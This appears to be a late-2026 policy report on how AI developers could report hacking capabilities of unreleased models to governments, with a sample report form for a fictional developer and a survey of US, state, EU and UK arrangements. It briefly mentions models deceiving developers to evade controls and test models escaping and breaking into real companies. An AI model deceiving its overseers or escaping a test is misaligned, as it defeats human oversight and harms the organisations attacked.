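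A legal duty takes time to set up. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rule for the 72-hour incident reports was still under White House review, more than a year after its legal deadline. The plan suggests using contracts called information sharing and access agreements in the meantime. In these, the developer promises accurate and complete reports, and agencies promise to keep them confidential and use them only for agreed purposes. The government could start using these agreements quickly, but a company with something to hide could decline to sign.

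### A one-page capability report

The plan lists what a report should contain, including the developer's name, a standard identifier for the model, the sensitivity of the information, full test results and any safety measures. The form below includes these items, a request for help, and details that make hacking results easier to interpret. The last column shows how Alder, a fictional developer, might fill it in.

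| Field | What to write | Alder's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Company, address and someone who can answer questions at any hour | Alder, head of security testing |
| Model | Identifier, checkpoint and stage of development | A-7, checkpoint 31, in training |
| Sensitivity | Who may see the report | Coordinator, CAISI and the lead agency |
| Capability | What the model can do and which level it has passed | Exploits recently patched flaws; passed the alert level of 5 in 40 |
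| Evidence | Tests, number of attempts and the previous model's results | Exploited 14 of 40 flaws, one attempt each; A-6 exploited 1 |
| Test conditions | Scaffold, token budget, safeguards, and whether a larger budget would help | Plain scaffold, 50 million tokens per flaw, no safeguards; score still rising |
| Access | Who can use the model and how the company protects it | 30 staff, on a separate network |
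| Measures | Restrictions in place or planned | Wider staff use on hold |
| Timing | Planned release, and when others may catch up | Release in 10 weeks; open-weight models 4 to 7 months later |
| Request | What the developer wants from the government | An independent test, and any intelligence about attempts to steal A-7 |
| Next update | A date or event | In 30 days, or after the next checkpoint test |

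The coordinator can compare the new model's result with the previous model's to judge whether the gain is abrupt. The coordinator also needs the test conditions to judge how far the new result may understate the danger, because a larger token budget raised one model's time horizon about sixfold in AISI's tests.

The plan would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because they are commercially sensitive and thieves could use them to build a competing model. It would include the amount of computing power and the number, type and location of the chips. Those details could also help a thief, so they belong in a separate annex that fewer people can open. Working exploits and unpatched flaws should stay out of the form entirely and go to the maintainers of the affected software.

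The plan also proposes penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, and a way to check the reports. Without checks, a company could satisfy the rule by running weak tests and truthfully reporting the low scores.

### Triage and the next recipients

For triage, the plan would adapt a system that CISA uses to assign each software flaw one of four responses, called Track, Track*, Attend and Act. The plan uses this instead of a severity score out of ten because the result is a decision. But its users need to agree on what their terms mean. In the plan's example, one person might take a "high" danger to mean about ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more.

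For hacking, the main questions are how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, who can use it, and how soon others will have something similar. A moderate gain might call for tracking if only 30 people can use the model, but could require immediate action if the model is open-weight, because no one can withdraw it.

Companies and known experts could sign their reports electronically so that the coordinator reads theirs first. Employees also need a way to report when their company won't. The plan notes that existing government hotlines usually lack AI experts, and it proposes a special unit and legal protection from retaliation. Developers also need a clear address for reports from outside researchers, who may otherwise post their discoveries online.

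After triage, the coordinator sends the report to a working group for the kind of danger it describes. The group verifies the claim, plans a response and brings in other defenders. If hundreds or thousands of lives could be at risk, the matter goes to the President and the National Security Council.

### What the developer gets back

In this design, most information flows from companies to the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a two-way channel. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies share classified information. Companies would contribute capability findings, suspicious patterns of use and signs of foreign targeting, but not proprietary information or logs that identify users. In return, they would learn what hostile states and groups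 are trying to do, so that they could design better tests and safeguards. The center would also run classified tests of models, and companies would help govern it.

Developers have little reason to report voluntarily if they get nothing back, so whether a voluntary channel works could depend on what they receive in return. Hersman would start with biological risks because channels for sharing information about cyberattacks are more developed. But those channels mostly carry news of flaws and attacks, so a center that began with biology would initially leave reports like Alder's without a suitable channel.

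Hersman names three think-tank proposals for sharing information between the government and AI developers. IAPS wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", which resembles the coordinator in the 2024 plan. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for giving national-security intelligence to developers, so that information would also flow back to them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends more information sharing with the AI industry. A government could combine these ideas by having one office receive reports and connecting that office to a classified facility for work that needs one.

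### One report from start to finish

Suppose Alder tests checkpoint 31 on a Monday and gets the result shown in the form above. On Wednesday it sends the coordinator a short notice, and on Friday it sends the full page. The coordinator confirms receipt and rates the report Attend, because the rise is steep but few people have access to the checkpoint. The coordinator also asks CAISI to repeat the test.

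A week later, CAISI has used its own scaffold to exploit 19 of the 40 flaws, five more than Alder managed. The coordinator raises the rating to Act, and CISA convenes the working group. Alder learns that its model is more capable than the company thought and, through an employee with a security clearance, that a foreign group has been trying to steal staff passwords. It postpones wider internal use and tightens access to the model.

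Meanwhile, the coordinator asks the other leading developers, without naming Alder, to run a similar test. One of them finds that one of its models is almost as capable. Alder's restrictions alone will not contain the capability for long, so the working group has a reason to hurry.

On day 24, the working group tells power companies, hospitals and banks to prepare to install urgent patches within two days. The notice contains no test scores and doesn't mention Alder. Alder and the agencies also use the model to look for flaws in important software and send what they find to the maintainers. Alder releases A-7 with safeguards on day 70. By then the operators have had 46 days to prepare, and they would have had none if the report had been due at release.

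The example assumes that CAISI is free to test immediately, that the other developers cooperate and that hospitals can act on the notice. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, but an early report leaves some time to try something else.

### Reasons to stay silent

A developer's lawyers may advise it not to report, even if it wants to help. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, named uncertainty about liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. The victim of a later attack might use a capability report in court as written proof that the company knew of a danger. Legal protection would help, but it should cover only the act of reporting. If it also covered what the company did next, a developer could report a dangerous model and then release it carelessly without fear of a lawsuit.

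Antitrust law is a more disputed obstacle. It limits cooperation between competitors, and companies worry that sharing information about their models could look like collusion. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, calls the legal roadblocks a myth. It cites a joint statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission distinguished technical threat data from sensitive business data such as prices. According to CNAS (2026), companies that shared threat information risked antitrust scrutiny and shareholder lawsuits before Congress passed a law on the subject in 2015. Its example is a financial industry group that learned of the ILOVEYOU worm in May 2000, hours before the government did, and didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. The worm eventually reached about a tenth of all internet-connected devices. The episode shows how much a few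 hours' warning can matter, though it doesn't prove that the group failed to alert the agencies because of legal fears.

The Internet Governance Project is probably right about ordinary threat data, such as the address of a malicious server. But a capability report can reveal to competitors how good a company's unreleased model is and when it will come out. The 2024 plan acknowledges that such information may be competitively sensitive. The problem is much smaller if companies report only to the coordinator, which then passes on anonymous or combined findings.

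Leaving training methods out of the form protects the most valuable trade secrets. The plan would also use an existing exemption from the Freedom of Information Act to keep competitors from obtaining reports through records requests.

Export controls can make it legally safer for a company to withhold findings than to share them. Hersman explains that a company may face civil or criminal penalties for passing on controlled technical findings, even to people who need them. The problem is most serious for weapons research, but it could also slow the sharing of findings about AI hacking with allies such as the UK. A formal center could establish who may receive which findings, though Hersman thinks some of the rules may need new legislation.

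Security clearances are slow to get, and Hersman expects cleared company staff to remain few and limited to US citizens. The center could rely on a small group of people with clearances, brief others on single issues, and write less sensitive versions of its findings for wider use. Alder could send its report without a clearance but would need one to receive classified information in return.

Companies also fear that the government will use a report against them. That fear grew after June 2026, when the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days. Hersman would bar the use of shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. But a government that learns of a serious danger can't promise to do nothing about it. It could more credibly promise not to punish a company for what an honest report reveals, while keeping the power to restrict a model on published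 grounds.

Attackers could learn from a leak what has become possible, and the risk rises with the number of recipients. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. This is a good reason to give the full report to very few people and send everyone else instructions that don't describe the capability. The coordinator would also be an attractive target for spies, so it should collect no more than it needs.

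### The record of government clearinghouses

Even if all these problems were solved, the channel might not be very useful. The Internet Governance Project argues that government clearinghouses fail to deliver timely information that defenders can act on, and opposes the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse proposed in Executive Order 14409. Its main evidence is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that lets computers exchange signs of attacks, such as suspicious internet addresses. In a January essay, the Internet Governance Project (2026) says the service delivers so much data without context that real threats are hard to find. It prefers groups run by each industry, where analysts who know the members' software check the information first.

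*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general, describes the service's record.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

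The decline is real, but the number of non-federal participants was 252, not the 304 given in the January essay. The volume of data depended on one or two contributors. Nearly all of the fall in 2022 happened because one federal participant, which had shared about 9 million items, left. Most of the recovery came from one company, which supplied 89% of the public collection in 2024. The auditors also blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. The users the auditors interviewed found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 they approached responded, and satisfied users may have been more likely to do so.

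The service is a cautionary example for a capability channel, but the two differ. The service handles millions of items, too many for analysts to read, while the coordinator would handle at most about 20 reports a week. The channel would also have to depend on a few contributors, because only a few companies build frontier models. If one of them stopped reporting, the government could lose information about a large part of the frontier, which strengthens the case for a legal duty to report. The criticism about context applies fully, because a hospital can't act on a benchmark score. The coordinator should therefore let industry groups turn its warnings into instructions for their members.

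The Internet Governance Project would rather have developers give models directly to defenders, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Defenders can then use the capability quickly, but the developer chooses who gets it, and everyone else has to wait. The group says Glasswing's club-like governance needs to evolve. Direct access and a reporting channel can also work together, as they do in Alder's case.

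The Internet Governance Project also wants Congress to let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire. The Act underlies the automated service, and it also protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat information with the government or each other. Letting it expire would therefore remove protection from the industry groups that the project prefers. The project praises one of these groups, the Cyber Threat Alliance, but the alliance's head, Michael Daniel, wants Congress to renew the Act and then update it for AI, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

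The Act has lapsed twice, for six weeks from 1 October 2025 and for three days from 31 January 2026. Daniel told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. This partly supports the view that companies overstate the legal obstacle, but the lapses were short, and members who already trusted one another could expect Congress to restore the protection.

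The Act is now due to expire on 11 December 2026 under a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, September 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups want a ten-year extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill includes one, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, won't support a long extension without limits on government pressure over online speech.

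Renewal might still leave capability reports unprotected. The Act covers signs of attacks, security vulnerabilities and defensive measures, but a report like Alder's describes an ability that nobody has yet used. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to update them. Until it does, a contract between a developer and the government can keep a report confidential but can't protect the developer from lawsuits by third parties.

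## The reporting arrangements in force

The United States has not built the single channel that the 2024 plan describes. As of December 2026, a developer with a worrying test result faces voluntary testing agreements, an executive order whose key documents are secret, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and a few state and European laws that mostly cover accidents. These arrangements differ in which developers they cover, what those developers report, how early and to whom they report it, and whether developers can refuse.

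### A federal duty, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 came closest to a legal duty to report hacking capability. It applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", whose dangers, under the order's definition, included the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Until the Commerce Department set a different threshold, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, how they protected the model's parameters, and what their safety tests had found. Reporting was mandatory because President Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence.

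President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report planned training runs, which gave the government notice before a model existed. No American arrangement since has required notice so early. But the order didn't provide a way to pass test results to the people who defend networks, and the rules for carrying it out were never finished. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order four months later.

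### CAISI's testing agreements

Since then, the US government has seen unreleased models mainly through agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. Edwards (2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*) reports that the May agreements build on earlier partnerships, which were renegotiated to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan. Under them, CAISI can test models before and after public release, including in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

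Retesting models after release can catch gains from better scaffolds. The taskforce is also useful because it gives CAISI a way to pass findings on to others. It is the closest thing that now exists to the working groups in the 2024 plan.

The weak point of these arrangements is timing, because the public descriptions include no deadline. A developer can therefore hand over a model as soon as it becomes worrying or wait until the week before launch, and can choose which checkpoint to send. Outsiders have seen few of CAISI's evaluations and can't tell whether any led a power company or a hospital to patch its systems sooner.

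### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models have crossed the threshold, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

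The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

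News reports often get the 30 days of government access wrong. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, for example, describes them as the 30 days before publication. In the order's text, they come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen long before the public gets it. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April. Had the framework existed, the government's access could have begun on 8 March, only 12 days after Anthropic opened the model to its staff and about three months before the public got a comparable model. The framework gives the government a decent lead time if the developer takes part and uses all 30 days.

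An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Breaking Defense reports that the president rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. His point about incentives is fair, since companies will submit fewer models to a voluntary scheme if it delays their releases by three months.

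The order is vaguer about what the government does with a finding. When the NSA designates a model, the developer can offer access and help choose partners, but nobody has to warn the organisations that weren't chosen. Even the developer receives the assessment only "as appropriate". A separate part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could therefore receive a tool without learning why it now needs one.

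### The framework nobody outside has seen

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was ready but declined to publish it. The next day it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended the briefing or spoke to someone who did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

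By that account, the framework covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible rather than early checkpoints. Several officials from different parts of the administration would run the review. The model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have limited access.

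Asking for near-final versions is reasonable because AISI's test of an early checkpoint understated what Mythos Preview could do. But the order lets developers ask about models "under development", and following the reported instruction gives up much of the early warning that this could provide. The government could get both early warning and a more accurate test by accepting a short notice at the first worrying checkpoint and testing the near-final version later.

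The limit on staff access is more promising, because a powerful model used internally can do damage before outsiders know about it. However, the limit would help only from the day of submission. Going by Anthropic's dates, staff could have used Mythos Preview freely for 12 days before the longest possible review began.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that a scheme built on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He's probably right, since a Chinese company gains little from Washington's goodwill. But the exclusion also applies to American open models, whose developers might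 well have cooperated. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit their models, and that some people argue the exclusion may push customers towards closed models that appear to have government approval.

Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including export blacklists, a rule making American hosts liable for security breaches, and an advisory against using the models. These measures could reduce the number of American companies that run a dangerous open model, but defenders wouldn't learn from them what the model can do, and attackers could still download it.

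### Secrecy, and one agency as judge

The government has only partly explained its secrecy. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and officials acknowledge the difference. One official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*) that the administration would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified, and that it was talking to many more companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

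The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret don't apply to the rules on confidentiality, timing or the choice of partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, as did Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, on 13 October. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a rule meant to give the US government early warning could delay that warning for the British government.

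The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Mistakes are fairly likely, because a test can saturate or a scaffold can be too weak, and a secret benchmark gets none of the public criticism that exposed such problems elsewhere.

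The federation's remedy is for the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

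The research centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies it judges. The federation accepts that an extra assessor takes time but calls the delay manageable. With at most 30 days available, it might be better for the centres to check the benchmark between models than to check every decision. Publishing the criteria for partners would be simpler, would reveal nothing about the benchmark, and would let a water company find out whether it qualifies.

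### How voluntary it is

The NSA can designate a model even if its developer declines to join the program, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out in a post that Breaking Defense quotes.

The larger doubt is what happens to a company that declines. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI released the model broadly after the administration gave its approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without any law behind it. The center is left-leaning and has little sympathy for the administration, but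 Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also speaks of a "de facto licensing regime".

Both events came before the August framework, so they are evidence of how the administration behaves, not of the framework's terms. The center also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Still, a company that watched it would have good reason to agree to the next request.

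This kind of pressure probably helps early warning by bringing in models that a purely voluntary scheme would miss. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before launching GPT-5.6, one of the few publicly documented cases of a developer giving the US government something like a capability report. But a company that fears losing a product may run easier tests or describe a borderline result more favorably. The center wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That would make the consequences of an honest report easier to predict.

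### The September pledge and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress reports. The president called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. As Duball describes it, the information goes to each company's own board, which could help a developer notice a jump in capability sooner but doesn't inform the government.

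On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other named members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, and is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and others.

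On paper, this is a plausible place to put a coordinator. It has a direct line to the president, its head oversees the intelligence agencies, and it is supposed to talk to both the companies that find dangerous capabilities and the organisations that must defend against them. But its stated task is coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. The announcement did not mention receiving or passing on capability reports, and the named members don't include anyone from CISA or CAISI.

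### Gold Eagle handles flaws, not capabilities

Gold Eagle, the most visible product of Executive Order 14409, is a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports rather than a warning system. AI models now find flaws faster than maintainers can read about them, and several teams may scan the same program and report the same bug. At the launch, the White House (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the agencies involved and said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws.

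Reports enter the clearinghouse through VINCE, a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon. Software removes duplicates and helps check that the flaws are real. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are urgent, work on fixes and get them to the people who need them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch on 14 July, officials were still building a way to distribute information about the flaws without leaking it. The clearinghouse also relied on open-source organisations and infrastructure companies that the government did not name, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*.

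None of these stages provides for reporting that a model has become much better at writing exploits. Gold Eagle doesn't take incident reports either. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide for companies from the law firm Wiley, explains that reports of attacks in progress still go through the existing incident channels and ordinary flaw reports through VINCE.

The clearinghouse could nonetheless provide indirect evidence of a jump in capability. If it recorded which model found each flaw and what the search cost, a sudden rise in serious flaws found per dollar would suggest that a model had improved. This evidence would arrive only once people were using the model, so it would be more useful for checking the NSA's tests than for replacing them. The Treasury, NSA and CISA have leading roles in both the clearinghouse and the frontier-model framework, so they could compare the clearinghouse's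 records with the test results, though the order doesn't require them to.

The clearinghouse has little to show for its work yet. Cybersecurity Dive found the clearinghouse's value still unclear a month after the launch and interviewed several experienced critics. Katie Moussouris, who has worked on vulnerability disclosure for decades, thought that sending maintainers checked, de-duplicated reports would have real value "if it is executed well". She also warned that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months, and that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract every capable spy. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and would have preferred to rebuild CISA. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard doubted that most finders would go to the clearinghouse first, but thought it suited flaws that need national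 coordination.

Moussouris asked the government to record a baseline, because otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. The obvious measure is the time from a valid report to an installed patch. Mandiant, a security company, said in March that patches were arriving on average seven days after exploits. The number of reports Gold Eagle produces won't matter much if that gap doesn't close for the software it covers.

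The arrangements for reporting vulnerabilities to CISA have already changed once. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that CISA would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require it for all reports to CISA after 17 November. People can still send reports to the center through the old portal, but they shouldn't expect CISA to act on them.

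Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. At the launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed. Its protections expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

### California and New York

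California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been binding since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

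California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff can use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes in writing. No other American law in force requires reports of this kind about unreleased models.

Three months between filings is a long time at the current pace. If a worrying result is equally likely to come at any point in the quarter, the state would wait about six weeks on average to hear of it, as long as Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement. If the result came just after a filing, the state would hear of it after the partners had the model.

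The law's definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger limitation. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Its hacking provision covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that writes exploits for a human attacker doesn't clearly fit, although Mythos Preview's best-documented jump was in that skill. A cautious developer would report such a model anyway, but one that wanted to stay silent could argue that the definition doesn't cover it.

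SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines are reasonable, but the definition is again narrow. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose top hacking model was stolen would have no duty to report under that clause until someone was hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

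The Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The office's first annual summary, with identifying details removed, is due from January 2027 and should give outsiders their first evidence of what companies have reported.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has to report under it yet. The amended act closely follows California's law, but developers must report sooner, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and insurers and is therefore a more suitable recipient than its name suggests. Faster notice is welcome, but developers will still report only after something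 has gone wrong.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the widest set of binding duties. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's limit, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. A company that plans its training runs usually knows well in advance, so notice can arrive before training ends. The notice gives the Commission the model's size, which is a poor guide to hacking skill.

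Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and have to show compliance another way. The Code lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and three of its provisions directly concern early warning.

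Signatories define tiers of risk and must forecast when a model will pass the highest tier they have already reached. They also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, with test results and a justification for release, by the time the model goes on the European market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they send an interim report first. They must update the report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance because new tools or a larger computing budget have made the model more capable. Reports on a company's most capable models are updated at least every six months.

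The updating rule requires developers to change a public model's European report if a better scaffold raises the model's hacking ability, even if nobody has trained or released a new model. Other arrangements mostly ignore this case. At the pace AISI has measured, updating reports every six months would be too slow on its own.

For serious incidents, the Code's deadlines depend on the harm.

| What has happened | Deadline for the first report |
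|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Theft counts here without anyone being injured, which is a clear improvement on California's definition.

Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn. The panel doesn't rely on the developer's judgement, so it could flag an open-weight model whose developer reported nothing. But the scientists would need enough access and computing power to find the problem.

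The main weakness of Europe's reporting rules is that developers don't have to submit the full report until market release. A developer can use a model internally for months, or offer it only to partners outside Europe, before the AI Office receives that report. The office is also a regulator, not a cyber defence agency, so it would have to pass any warning on to others before the warning reached, for example, a hospital in Lyon.

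### Britain, the industry forum and the channel with China

AISI has no licensing power and tests unreleased models because developers let it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding with the UK government. In practice, AISI has had good access. It published results for Mythos Preview within weeks of the announcement and later received a newer checkpoint. It also publishes far more than CAISI does, and this helps defenders who have no security clearance.

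AISI is linked to Britain's cyber defence through the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI measures what models can do, while the centre tracks active attackers and advises the organisations they target. The centre's free Early Warning service alerts British organisations to suspicious activity and weaknesses on their own networks, but it doesn't cover the abilities of new models. No statute sets a deadline for turning a test result into advice for, say, a water company, so the speed depends on the working relationship between the two bodies.

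Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern". The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is unusual among the arrangements because it explicitly covers capabilities. If one company reports that a training method has greatly improved its model's exploits, the others could test for the same effect within days.

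But a company has commercial reasons to say little about an unreleased model. The exchanges are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the other members knew about Mythos Preview before April. The agreement leaves out the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. A warning among members reaches people who can restrict their own models, but it doesn't by itself reach the operators of the networks at risk.

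The newest arrangement is between the governments of the United States and China. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped test model for a deliberate attack, a plausible danger after a year in which models under test broke into real companies. The channel is much less likely to carry capability reports, because each government would be telling its main rival how good its best hacking tools are.

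### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Developers covered | What they report | When | Who receives it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Five American companies by May 2026 | The model, for testing | When the developer offers it | CAISI and other agencies | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Closed-model developers that take part | The model, for testing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | NSA and other agencies | The label is; access isn't |
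| Gold Eagle | Any participant | Software flaws | After someone finds a flaw | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War | No |
| SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Risks from internal use; incidents | Every three months; 15 days or 24 hours | California's emergency office | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Incidents | 72 hours | New York's financial regulator | From January 2027 |
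| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Model Report; incidents | At market release; 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | The Act is; companies choose whether to sign the Code |
| AISI | Developers that agree | The model, for testing | Often before release | AISI and its partners | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Capabilities, flaws and threats | No public deadline | Other members | By agreement |
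| US and China channel | None directly | Incidents | After the event | The other government | No |

### What falls between them

No binding rule requires a developer to tell a cyber defence agency promptly that an unreleased model has become dangerous at hacking. Under the binding rules, developers report to an emergency office, a financial regulator and an AI regulator, mostly at release or after harm has occurred. The arrangements with CAISI, the NSA and AISI, which have the right experts, depend on the developer's consent. A developer can give early warning by calling CAISI on the day it discovers the capability, but it can usually wait until launch without breaking the law.

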